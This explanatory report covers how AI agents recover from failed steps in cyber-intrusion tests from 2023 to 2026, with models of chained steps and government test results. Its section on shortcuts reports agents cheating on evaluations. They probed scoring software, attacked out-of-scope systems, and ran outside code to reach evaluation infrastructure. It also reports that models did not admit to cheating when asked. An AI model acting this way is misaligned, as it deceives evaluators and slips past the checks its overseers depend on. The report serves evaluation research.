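# Recovery from Failed Steps by AI Agents in Cyber-Intrusion Tests, 2023 to 2026

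## What recovery from a failed step means and how tests can show it

A cyber-intrusion test measures how far a person or program can get in breaking into computer systems built or set aside for the purpose. Since 2023, AI developers, government institutes and security firms have run such tests on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know how much a model could help an attacker and how much it could do with nobody directing it. An intrusion takes many steps, and some of them go wrong. A command may return an error, a password may be out of date, or a server may run different software from what the first scan suggested. Newer models get further in these tests than older ones did. One proposed reason is that they recover better when a step fails, but rising scores alone do not establish this.

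The agent under test is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it reaches the goal or uses up its allowance. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes each pass through the loop as a piece of reasoning, an action and an observation from the environment. The model chooses each action based on the goal and everything in the record so far, which normally includes failed commands and their error messages. The scaffold is the software that runs the commands and manages the model's memory. The transcript is the full record of reasoning, commands and results in one run.

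Most intrusion tests are either capture-the-flag tasks or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete many steps, each of which makes the next possible. In both, the tester usually sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one run and also serves as a measure of the computing used. A token is a word or part of one. Some testers limit the number of turns instead.

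Two changes in training might also make an agent better at repairing its mistakes. The first is training a model to use extended reasoning, which is text it writes to itself before acting. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), dates their emergence to late 2024. The second is agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model acts with tools over many steps during training and receives a reward for the outcome. A longer run or more knowledge of security might have the same effect.

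### The parts of a recovery

A failed step is an action that does not bring the agent closer to its goal, whether or not an error message appears. Recovery means noticing a failed step, finding the cause, and reaching the sub-goal by a corrected or different route in the same run. The same-run condition matters because testers usually give an agent several attempts at each task. Success on the fifth attempt shows that the agent can do the task, but it may have involved no repair. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, sets the stricter condition that the restored state must behave like the intended one, so that the same later actions produce the same outcomes. An agent that backs out of a mistake but leaves a session closed would not meet this condition.

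Noticing, like the other verbs in that definition, refers to an agent's text and actions and implies nothing about a mind. It is easy when the environment reports the fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke the tools of agents doing ordinary tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and recorded whether they treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% figure somewhat overstates how well they detect wrong values. Security work also has faults that produce no error. For example, a scan that misses a machine looks the same as a scan of a network without that machine.

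*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found the same weakness in agents that worked with files and databases. When a tool returned truncated or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. But whether an agent notices a mistake depends on its environment as well as on the model. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, command-line work and science. The software engineering agents overlooked the first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error trace exposed the mistake. Command-line agents usually noticed the first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. Any agent will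 therefore look better at recovery in a cyber range that gives clear feedback than in one that gives little.

Diagnosis is the search for a failure's cause, which often lies in an earlier step than the one that visibly failed. Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. Only 35% of mistakes in the actions themselves, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, were fresh, compared with 69% of mistakes in reasoning. An agent that corrects only the failed command may therefore leave the cause in place. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for penetration testing, which is authorised intrusion done to find weaknesses. It separates failures in which the agent has the right approach but gets the command wrong from those in which it searches badly or loses track of what it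 has already done. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on XBOW, a benchmark whose tasks typically take one to three steps. On GOAD, a practice network where an attack must chain five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tools.

Revising the plan is the next part of recovery, and researchers tend to measure it crudely. Kraishan counts an agent as having replanned when its next action differs from the failed one in tool or arguments, so even a pointless variation counts. The study's result for a tool that was removed altogether is more informative, because retrying cannot bring the tool back and only a new plan will help. Of the four faults in the study, this was the only one that clearly lowered recovery.

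After a failed step, an agent must also decide whether to persist with a route or abandon it. Kaynar and colleagues set up their testbed so that time-outs, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, while missing files and refused permissions never did. On the faults that never cleared, agents that retried the same visibly failing call three or more times ended with a correct answer in 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for agents that retried once or not at all. The hardest faults may also prompt the most retries, which could explain part of the gap. In security tasks, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* describes agents that go deep into a single line of attack without enough reconnaissance and miss easier ones, and *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) lists looping among the failures that persisted across every architecture it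 covers. Giving up too soon is harder to detect than persisting too long, because a transcript doesn't show what the next try would have done.

Agents do not always go through these parts in order. In data that Duan and colleagues collected, agents recovered from 725 errors, 172 of them with no visible moment of recognition. In one of their examples, an agent keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then picks the right product with no diagnosis in the transcript.

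### A chain of linked steps

A small model shows why the final score of a test says so little about recovery. Suppose that an intrusion consists of n steps and that the agent must complete all of them. Let p be the first-attempt success, the chance that a step works the first time the agent tries it, and let r be the chance that the agent recovers after a failure. A step can then end well in two ways: at once, with probability p, or after a failure and a recovery, with probability (1 − p)r. The chance of completing the whole chain is

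(p + (1 − p)r)^n.

One of AISI's ranges has n = 32 steps. If p = 0.9, so that nine steps in ten work at the first try, an agent that never recovers (r = 0) completes the chain with probability 0.9^32, or about 3%. If it recovers from half of its failures, each step ends well with probability 0.95, and completion rises to about 19%. At r = 0.9, each step ends well with probability 0.99, and completion reaches about 72%. Better recovery alone can therefore take an agent from almost certain failure to success in most of its runs, even if its first tries fail as often as before.

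An agent with p = 0.99 and r = 0 never recovers, so its first failure ends the run. It also completes the chain about 72% of the time (0.99^32), because its overall chance of getting past each step is the same 0.99. Many other pairs of p and r give the same result.

| First-attempt success (p) | Recovery after failure (r) | First-try failures expected over 32 steps | Chance of completing all 32 |
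|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.4 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 72% |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.32 | 72% |

A step fails for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), where 1 − p is the rate of first errors and 1 − r is the share of those errors that go unrepaired. Halving either factor has the same effect on this probability, so final outcomes alone cannot show which one changed. Running the test more often only gives a more precise estimate of the product. To separate the factors, a tester has to look inside the runs or hold one factor fixed.

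There is some evidence that models improve both by making fewer errors and by recovering from more of them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on several sets of test questions. On two of these, MathVista and MMMU, the reasoning models made logical errors in 32–45% of cases, against 53–55% for the ordinary models. Both recovered about equally often, so the reasoning models' advantage came from making fewer errors. On tests that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered at two to three times the rate of the ordinary models. These tests do not involve intrusion, but they show that an accuracy score can rise for either reason without distinguishing between them.

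The formula makes assumptions that do not hold in real runs. It treats steps as independent and gives all of them the same p and r. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, the step after a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% at the command line. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Errors cluster, so a single p describes neither case well. The formula also assumes that every mistake can be undone. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, such as needless deletions, and judged three quarters of them irreversible. An agent in an intrusion can likewise crash a service it needs or lock itself out of an account. If one failure in ten cannot be repaired, the chance of completing the chain with p = 0.9 and r = 0.9 drops from 72% to about 54%.

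The comparison to a chain holds in one respect, because a single unrepaired error can make the whole run fail. Among 727 runs with errors in the data of Duan and colleagues, agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Testers can draw on completion rates, changes in success with the token budget, transcripts coded by people or models, and faults they introduce on purpose. Completion rates are the easiest to collect and to compare between models. On a cyber range, testers can also record how many steps the agent completed, which is more informative than a pass or fail. If most runs stop at the same step, the cause is more likely to be a single hard obstacle than a general tendency to err. Neither measure identifies recovery,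 as the chain shows. AISI also cautions that bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving it, so a pass rate alone may understate what the model can do.

Curves of success against token budget give more information about recovery, because recovery uses tokens. Suppose each step in the 32-step chain succeeds on the first try with probability p = 0.9, and each repair attempt works half the time, independently of the others. An agent whose budget allows one repair attempt per failure completes the chain 19% of the time. If the budget allows three, the chance of recovering from a failed step, r, rises to 0.875 and completion rises to about 67%, although the agent is no more skilled at any single repair. One would expect the curve to keep rising if extra attempts help, whereas a curve that flattens early suggests that a larger budget does not rescue failed runs.

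AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports curves of success against token budget from AISI and from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Older models mostly levelled off quickly, which AISI attributes partly to poor recovery from failures, along with trouble keeping track of state and planning far ahead. Models from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A rising curve does not prove recovery, because some tasks are long enough to need many tokens even from an agent that never errs. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the effect came from the scaffold, which included a tool for compacting the history to keep runs going. The curves also bear on persistence, as AISI expects the cost of each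 success to fall as budgets grow and then rise once extra turns only prolong runs that contain a fatal error or follow a fruitless path.

Transcripts offer the only direct view of a failure and its repair. A transcript holds the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A coder reads it and marks where an error begins, where the agent recognises it and where it is resolved. For successful runs of coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (2026) also counts the steps needed to return to a working path after a decisive error. For failed runs, it notes whether the agent ever shows awareness that the run has gone wrong. This can separate an agent that had no sign of trouble from one that had a sign and did not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)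 reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

A drawback of sorting runs by type of behaviour is that coders disagree. When Kaynar and colleagues had two language models do this, with types such as a loop of retries, drift from the goal, or a made-up answer, the models chose the same type for only 67% of runs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.58. The same models agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91, when asked only whether the final answer was correct, invented, or an admission of failure. Rahman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.77 among human annotators judging whether a run contained a first mistake, but only 0.30 between two language models using the finest categories of failure. Claims about whether agents recover are therefore more reliable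 than claims about how they recover.

Two further difficulties affect any recovery rate taken from transcripts. First, researchers count different things, so their rates can differ without either being wrong. Duan and colleagues ask whether the agent fixed the local error, and find that it did so for 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. Rahman and colleagues ask whether a run still solved the whole task after a first mistake, and find that 30.5% did. Second, a recovery rate covers only the steps that failed, and these differ between models. For example, an older agent might fail at ten easy steps and ten hard ones, then recover from eight of the easy failures and one of the hard ones, a rate of 45%. A newer agent might get every easy step right the first time, fail at the same ten hard steps and recover from three. Its rate would be only 30%, even though it is better at both kinds of step. Duan and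 colleagues partly guard against this by also comparing models on the tasks in which every model made errors. On those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, though the two models may not have made the same errors.

Deliberately injected faults deal with the problem more thoroughly, because the tester decides what breaks and when, and every model faces the same kind of failure. They also need a comparison with fault-free runs. In Kraishan's study, an agent had recovered if it left the environment in the state that the same model had reached without a fault. But two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 59.6% after a time-out, which is close to that baseline, and 39.9% after the removal of a tool, which is well below it.

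Judging recovery also requires knowing what evidence the agent had when it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fed agents false information and recorded when contrary evidence became visible to them. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the falsehood and contrary evidence appeared at some point. It appeared before the agent first used the affected information in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 show an agent disregarding evidence it already had. In the other 27, the agent had not looked in time, which is a different fault and calls for a different remedy.

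None of these injected-fault experiments was an intrusion test. Their tasks were things like office work and customer service, and Kaynar and colleagues designed every task to have an alternative route, which a real network may not have. The failures also came from outside the agent, as broken tools or false readings, while many failures in an intrusion start with the agent's own wrong belief. The experiments give a clean estimate of r for the faults they injected, but it is an open question whether that estimate also holds on a cyber range.

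### When a shortcut passes for a recovery

An agent whose intended route to a flag fails may recognize the failure, drop the route, find another and return the correct string. Every measure described so far would count this as a good recovery, even if the new route went through the test's own scoring files or a machine outside the exercise. In either of those cases the agent has cheated, and a scorer who checks only the flag will not detect it.

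AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal in a way the task should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI used a language model to search transcripts of its capture-the-flag tasks for such actions and found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. Attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because the language model can miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

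The persistence that recovery tests reward can also lead a model to act outside its task. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The right decision at that point was to give up, but a score that counts only captured flags cannot reward that decision.

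The agent's own account is not enough to show whether a recovery was genuine either. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them, and they often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. A coder who relies on the agent's account will miss some shortcuts, so the commands need checking too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its evaluations, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

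The chain model gives a rough estimate of the error. Suppose that an agent with p = 0.9 and r = 0.5 finds a forbidden shortcut past half of a 32-step range, and that the shortcut always works. The agent then needs to complete only 16 steps, which raises its completion rate from 19% to 44%. A tester who knows p and assumes that the agent did all 32 steps would infer a recovery rate of about 0.75 instead of 0.5.

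A similar problem arose outside security in June, when METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. When it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, it estimated 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. When it discarded the cheating runs, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and no data remained for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a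 robust measurement.

A recovery rate also depends on how the tester counts forbidden shortcuts. Suppose an agent fails at 100 steps, repairs 40 by permitted means, gets past 20 by a forbidden shortcut and never gets past the other 40. Its recovery rate is 60% if the shortcuts count as recoveries, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if they are left out.

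## How the agents of 2023 to mid-2025 handled failure

When researchers first studied language models closely in intrusion tests, the models could not run commands themselves. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had certified penetration testers type in whatever GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard suggested and report the result without comment, even when they saw a mistake. The model therefore normally received the result of a failed step much as an agent would. The testers adjusted only commands that fitted an older version of a tool, so the models received no report of a few of their own errors.

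Deng and colleagues divided 13 target practice machines into 182 sub-tasks. GPT-4 broke into five machines and completed 95 sub-tasks, Bard broke into two and completed 50, and GPT-3.5 broke into one and completed 42. None of the models broke into either of the two hard machines. The researchers then sorted the causes of failure across 195 trials. The counts add up to 285, so some trials had more than one cause.

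| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of earlier results | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrong or invented command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not build a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The most common cause of failure was the loss of earlier results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which the study lists as 8,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 32,000 for GPT-4. Once a session outgrew the window, early findings dropped out. Without them, an agent has difficulty diagnosing a failed step and can't return to a route that is no longer in its record.

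The models also kept working on whatever the last few messages had raised, and rarely turned to another service on the same machine until they had run out of things to try on the current one. Experienced testers survey the whole target first and then choose where to focus. Together with the lost context, this habit kept a model on one service until the session reached an impasse. In many wrong commands, the model chose the right tool but set it up incorrectly, although some commands named tools that do not exist.

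GPT-4 had fewer failures of most kinds than GPT-3.5 and Bard, but it failed more often at building an exploit, probably because it reached that stage more often. It also made more needless attempts to guess passwords. Deng and colleagues counted 92, against 75 by GPT-3.5 and 68 by Bard.

### A written record of failed steps

Deng and colleagues built a scaffold, also called PentestGPT, to deal with these faults. One part keeps a task tree, an outline of the whole test that marks each item as completed, failed or still to do. A second part turns the next item into exact commands, and a third condenses tool output. After every update, the scaffold checks the tree and sends it back for correction if the model has changed anything other than the lowest-level items.

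With this scaffold, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly. Part of the trouble in the first experiment was therefore the lack of a record, which software could supply without changing the model. The gain may not come from better recovery alone, because the tree also helps with planning and the separate command writer may reduce first errors. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reports that PentestGPT still lost context, favoured recent material and invented commands in long sessions.

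*AutoPT* (2024) describes the same fixation in agents that attack web applications. An agent tried a ready-made exploit that had nothing to do with the target, and the server replied that the page did not exist. The agent kept adjusting the details of the request instead of trying another exploit. Even a novice human tester, the paper notes, switches after one or two such failures. The agent noticed the error but treated it as a fault in the wording of the request, when it was evidence against the whole approach. *AutoPT* adds that keeping the full message history does not solve the problem, because long histories run into the context window limit.

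### Capture-the-flag tasks with short runs

Capture-the-flag tasks let testers run agents without a person in the loop. *InterCode* (2023) gave models a command line and 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. It chose such puzzles partly because they require an agent to change strategy when a plan yields nothing useful. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 and struggled where a task needed several steps of investigation, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). Some of the other 60 don't count against the model, since a later retest, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), repaired minor faults in the test software and left out some tasks as unsolvable.

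*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on harder material, 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. It measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Each agent had one attempt per task, with at most 15 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5%, and Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, 10% each. Without hints, no agent solved any task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, but at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the tasks at or below that mark.

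The scaffold showed the model only its instructions and the last three rounds, so an error in round 4 was no longer visible by round 8 unless the agent copied it forward. The agent could do this because each response had to include a reflection on the last result, a plan and a log as well as the command. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these fields helped by removing everything except the command and taking the best of three attempts. The share of tasks solved fell from 17.5% to 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 17.5% to 12.5% for GPT-4o. These drops, of one task and two tasks, are too small to show that written reflection helped the agents recover.

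Zhang and colleagues also ran the tasks in a guided form, with a series of questions that led to the flag. In one run, GPT-4o named the wrong file when asked where a vulnerability was. The next question happened to mention the right file, which corrected the mistake, and GPT-4o answered that question and the rest correctly, including the flag. Even with this help, full solutions stayed rare. The share of tasks GPT-4o fully solved rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 17.5% to 15%. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the attack even after the questions had pointed to the right technique.

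### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The 11-minute barrier depended partly on the set-up. In November, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October. On the Cybench tasks, models had up to 100 messages per attempt, ten attempts per task and a full record of every earlier step. All four models compared solved, at least once, a task that had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes.

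Ten attempts give more chances than one, but the average success rate per attempt was also higher in US AISI's tests than in *Cybench*. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 25.3% per attempt, against 17.5% in *Cybench*; o1-preview averaged 25.8%, against 10%; and GPT-4o averaged 19.0%, against 12.5%. US AISI had also fixed bugs in some tasks and supplied more tools, so longer runs and a fuller memory don't explain the whole difference. Still, much of what looked like a limit of the models in *Cybench* came from the test conditions.

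US AISI then measured how much run length mattered by counting only the successes that came within a given number of messages. With a limit of 15, every agent's success rate fell significantly. With a limit of 50, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was less than one percentage point lower than with 100, which US AISI took as a sign that going beyond 100 would have only a modest effect. The agents of late 2024 thus benefited from some room to correct their mistakes, but additional messages fairly soon stopped helping much.

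The results for individual tasks support the same conclusion. The upgraded model solved 13 of the 40 tasks at least once, and eight of those in all ten attempts. It never solved the other 27. If its failures had been mostly bad luck, it should have solved more of the tasks in ten fresh starts. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. So on most of the unsolved tasks, the model met an obstacle that it could not pass by any route it was likely to try.

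Britain's AISI investigated what kind of obstacle this was, using its own set of 47 tasks, 15 public and 32 private, which experts had graded by the skill required. The upgraded model solved 90% of the easiest group in at least one of ten attempts and 36% of the next group, which corresponds to the skill of a security worker with one to three years of experience. AISI then helped the model with tasks it had failed, either by adding hints to the instructions or by letting a person approve, edit and redirect the agent's output during the run.

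Help did not enable the model to complete any of the three tasks that AISI describes. On a task with three vulnerabilities, it consistently found two but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, even with hints. On another, it sometimes named the right vulnerability but failed to write a working exploit, even when given the correct strategy and a skeleton of the code. On a network task, it found all the devices and formed a correct plan once it understood the goal, but could not carry out the plan even with a person guiding it.

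In these cases a person did much of the work of noticing and diagnosing errors, but the runs still failed because the agent could not execute the corrected step. This complicates any account that blames early failures on poor recovery in general, because an agent that knows exactly what went wrong may still lack the skill to fix it. However, three tasks are a small sample, and they came from the harder end of the set, where execution is most likely to be the bottleneck.

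### The Shanghai test of July 2025

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* drew a broad conclusion about recovery from a larger comparison of 18 models on the 40 Cybench tasks. The lab tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, for 21 configurations in all. Each configuration had one run per task, with a limit of 30 messages and three chances to submit a flag. The prompt contained only the essentials, and agents kept the history of the whole run.

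The best score was 25%, from DeepSeek-R1, and three configurations solved nothing. Together, the 21 configurations produced 90 solves in 840 runs, or about 11%. Most solves were again on tasks that the fastest human team had solved in under 11 minutes. The laboratory highlights two exceptions, one that had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes and one that had taken more than two hours. Later models have scored well above those of 2023 to mid-2025 on both capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges.

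Of the 90 solves, 83 came on the first submission. The laboratory reported that when a first submission was wrong, later ones rarely succeeded. The agents tended to abandon the approach or repeat the same flawed process, and few found the error and adjusted.

It also distinguishes two kinds of failed run. In the first, the agent reached the message limit without a solution, which the laboratory calls a "cautious yet disoriented" style. Weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B often failed this way, as did strong ones such as o4-mini on tasks beyond them. In the second, the agent submitted three wrong flags, which the laboratory calls a "confident yet flawed" style. This was most pronounced in models like Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The data behind these labels show only which limit a run hit first, not the agent's temperament. A run that stopped at the message limit may have been going in circles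 or may have been close to finding the flag.

#### What a first submission shows

The main problem with the conclusion is that a submission is the last step of a run, and the failures that matter for recovery usually happen earlier. Suppose an agent tries a command that returns an error, corrects it, follows a false lead, goes back, and reads the flag from a file. If the scorer accepts its first submission, the run counts as a first-attempt success even though the agent recovered at least twice. Flags also tend to follow a fixed format, so an agent can often recognise one before submitting anything. An agent that recovered well would therefore also get most of its solves on the first submission.

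The ratio of 83 to 90 also does not measure recovery after a wrong submission, because it covers only successful runs. A recovery rate needs all the runs that included a wrong first submission. Seven of those ended in a solve. The ratio would be the same whether another 13 ended in failure, for a recovery rate of 35% (7 of 20), or another 193 did, for a rate of 3.5% (7 of 200).

The runs were also short. The report's text gives a limit of 30 messages and its chart caption gives 15 rounds, which agree if a round is one message from the agent and one reply from the environment. US AISI had found significant losses in every model it tested at a limit of 15 actions.

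A short round limit can make an agent that recovers from every failure look as if it cannot correct itself. Suppose a task requires ten successful commands, each command works 60% of the time, and the agent runs one command per round, carrying on after each failure. It would finish within 15 rounds in about 40% of runs and within 30 rounds in more than 99%.

The short message limit does not explain every failure. An agent that submitted three wrong flags before its messages ran out had learned twice that its answer was wrong and still submitted another wrong one. Such runs are evidence of poor recovery, at least from a mistaken final answer. Some of the wrong flags may have been decoys, since the files that Cybench gives an agent can include a dummy flag while the real one is on the target server. To recover after submitting the dummy, an agent would have needed to realize that it had not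 yet broken into anything.

The laboratory's observation that agents often dropped an approach entirely is also ambiguous, since a switch to another route may itself be a recovery.

On the other hand, the scores could be too high, because agents had unrestricted internet access and the competition organisers have published detailed write-ups of the tasks. A flag found through a write-up would normally be correct on the first submission. Each model had only one run per task, so a single lucky or unlucky run moves its score by 2.5 percentage points, and small gaps between models, such as 22.5% against 20%, mean little.

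### Looping, lost context and misused tools

Transcripts of penetration-testing agents support the laboratory's impression better than its submission counts do. *From Capabilities to Performance*, published in September 2025, examined six systems on practice machines. Three were single models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini), and three, including PentestGPT, were scaffolds that divide the work among several modules. Looping was most evident in the systems whose modules did not pass their results to one another. These agents repeated commands that had already worked, or retried a sub-task with no record of how the last attempt had ended.

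Agents also misused tools by issuing malformed commands and choosing invalid settings, and they kept doing so even when they had corrective feedback. Unlike an agent that loops because it has lost the record of its earlier steps, an agent that repeats a malformed command with the error message in view has the relevant information but does not use it.

*From Capabilities to Performance* also attributes 68% of looping to instructions with no explicit stopping condition and 22% to modules that did not share memory. It attributes 57% of wrong commands to ambiguous instructions. Half of the gaps in handling particular tools and tasks came from information buried in long prompts, and 30% from a tendency to produce an answer whatever the circumstances.

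If these shares are right, much of the poor recovery in this period came from how people had built and instructed the agents. The shares may be imprecise, however, because the study attributes 30% of wrong commands to drift in the model's word-by-word output and 13% to randomness in sampling, and these two causes would look much alike in a transcript.

All six systems failed every attempt at tasks that required intercepting live traffic between two machines. The agents repeatedly chose methods that the target's configuration ruled out, without checking the configuration first. In one simulated exercise, the models failed to recognise login details that appeared in the traffic in plain text. The study attributes these failures partly to the agent loop, in which the agent works from text descriptions of the network and cannot react within a fraction of a second. By the time the agent reads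 that an attempt has failed, the exchange it wanted to intercept may be over.

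## Government test results from 2023 to December 2026

The studies of early agents used different tasks, limits and scaffolds, so their scores do not show a trend over time. AISI has tested models on intrusion tasks since 2023, and its results are easier to compare across years. However, nearly all of them are completion rates, which do not show whether a higher rate comes from fewer errors or better recovery. AISI has also commented directly, a few times, on what agents do when a step fails.

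### Single tasks at four levels

AISI's "narrow tasks" are self-contained problems that test a particular skill, such as exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (roughly one to three years in security), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten).

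In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By December 2025, when AISI published the report, the best models succeeded 50% of the time on average. Also in 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36% on apprentice tasks in 2024 is not comparable, because these averages count every attempt, while the joint test counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

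Progress was even faster on expert tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at these tasks in April 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on expert tasks and 2.5 million on apprentice tasks, so the apprentice and expert success rates were measured under different conditions.

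Some of the rise at every level may have come from better scaffolds, the software around the models. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, changing its instructions, its command tool and the way the agent managed long runs. The model's success rate on development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. Any of these changes could have helped the agent repair errors, or could just as easily have prevented some, and AISI measured the combined effect of the changes.

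Even a single task calls for some recovery, since solving it may take dozens of commands. But the agent has only one problem to solve, and a wrong turn wastes little besides tokens. In late 2025, models were much weaker when they had to link problems together. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the first three of nine flags on one of AISI's ranges. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three, but success on the other two remained low. AISI scored each flag in isolation, so early failures that cut off the rest of the chain do not explain the low scores. The models also lacked the skill or persistence for those stages.

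### The time horizon

Success rates become hard to compare over several years because models outgrow the easy tasks. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR does this for software tasks, but AISI focuses on an 80% success rate instead of 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) explains the method. AISI defines the length of each narrow task as the time a human expert would take. It runs each model on the tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then estimates the model's 80% time horizon from its success rates. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date.

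In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

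The chain model can be adapted to show what a doubling would mean for recovery. Suppose that an agent makes e errors per hour of expert time and repairs a share r of them. Unrepaired errors then arrive at a rate of λ = e(1 − r) per hour, and if a single one ends the run, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

exp(−λt).

The 80% horizon is the t at which this equals 0.8, which is about 0.22/λ. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months corresponds to a λ that halves every 4.7 months. The trend cannot show whether e fell or r rose. In this simple model, the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, and both double at the same pace. The equal pace agrees with AISI's November 2025 estimate of an 8-month doubling time for both.

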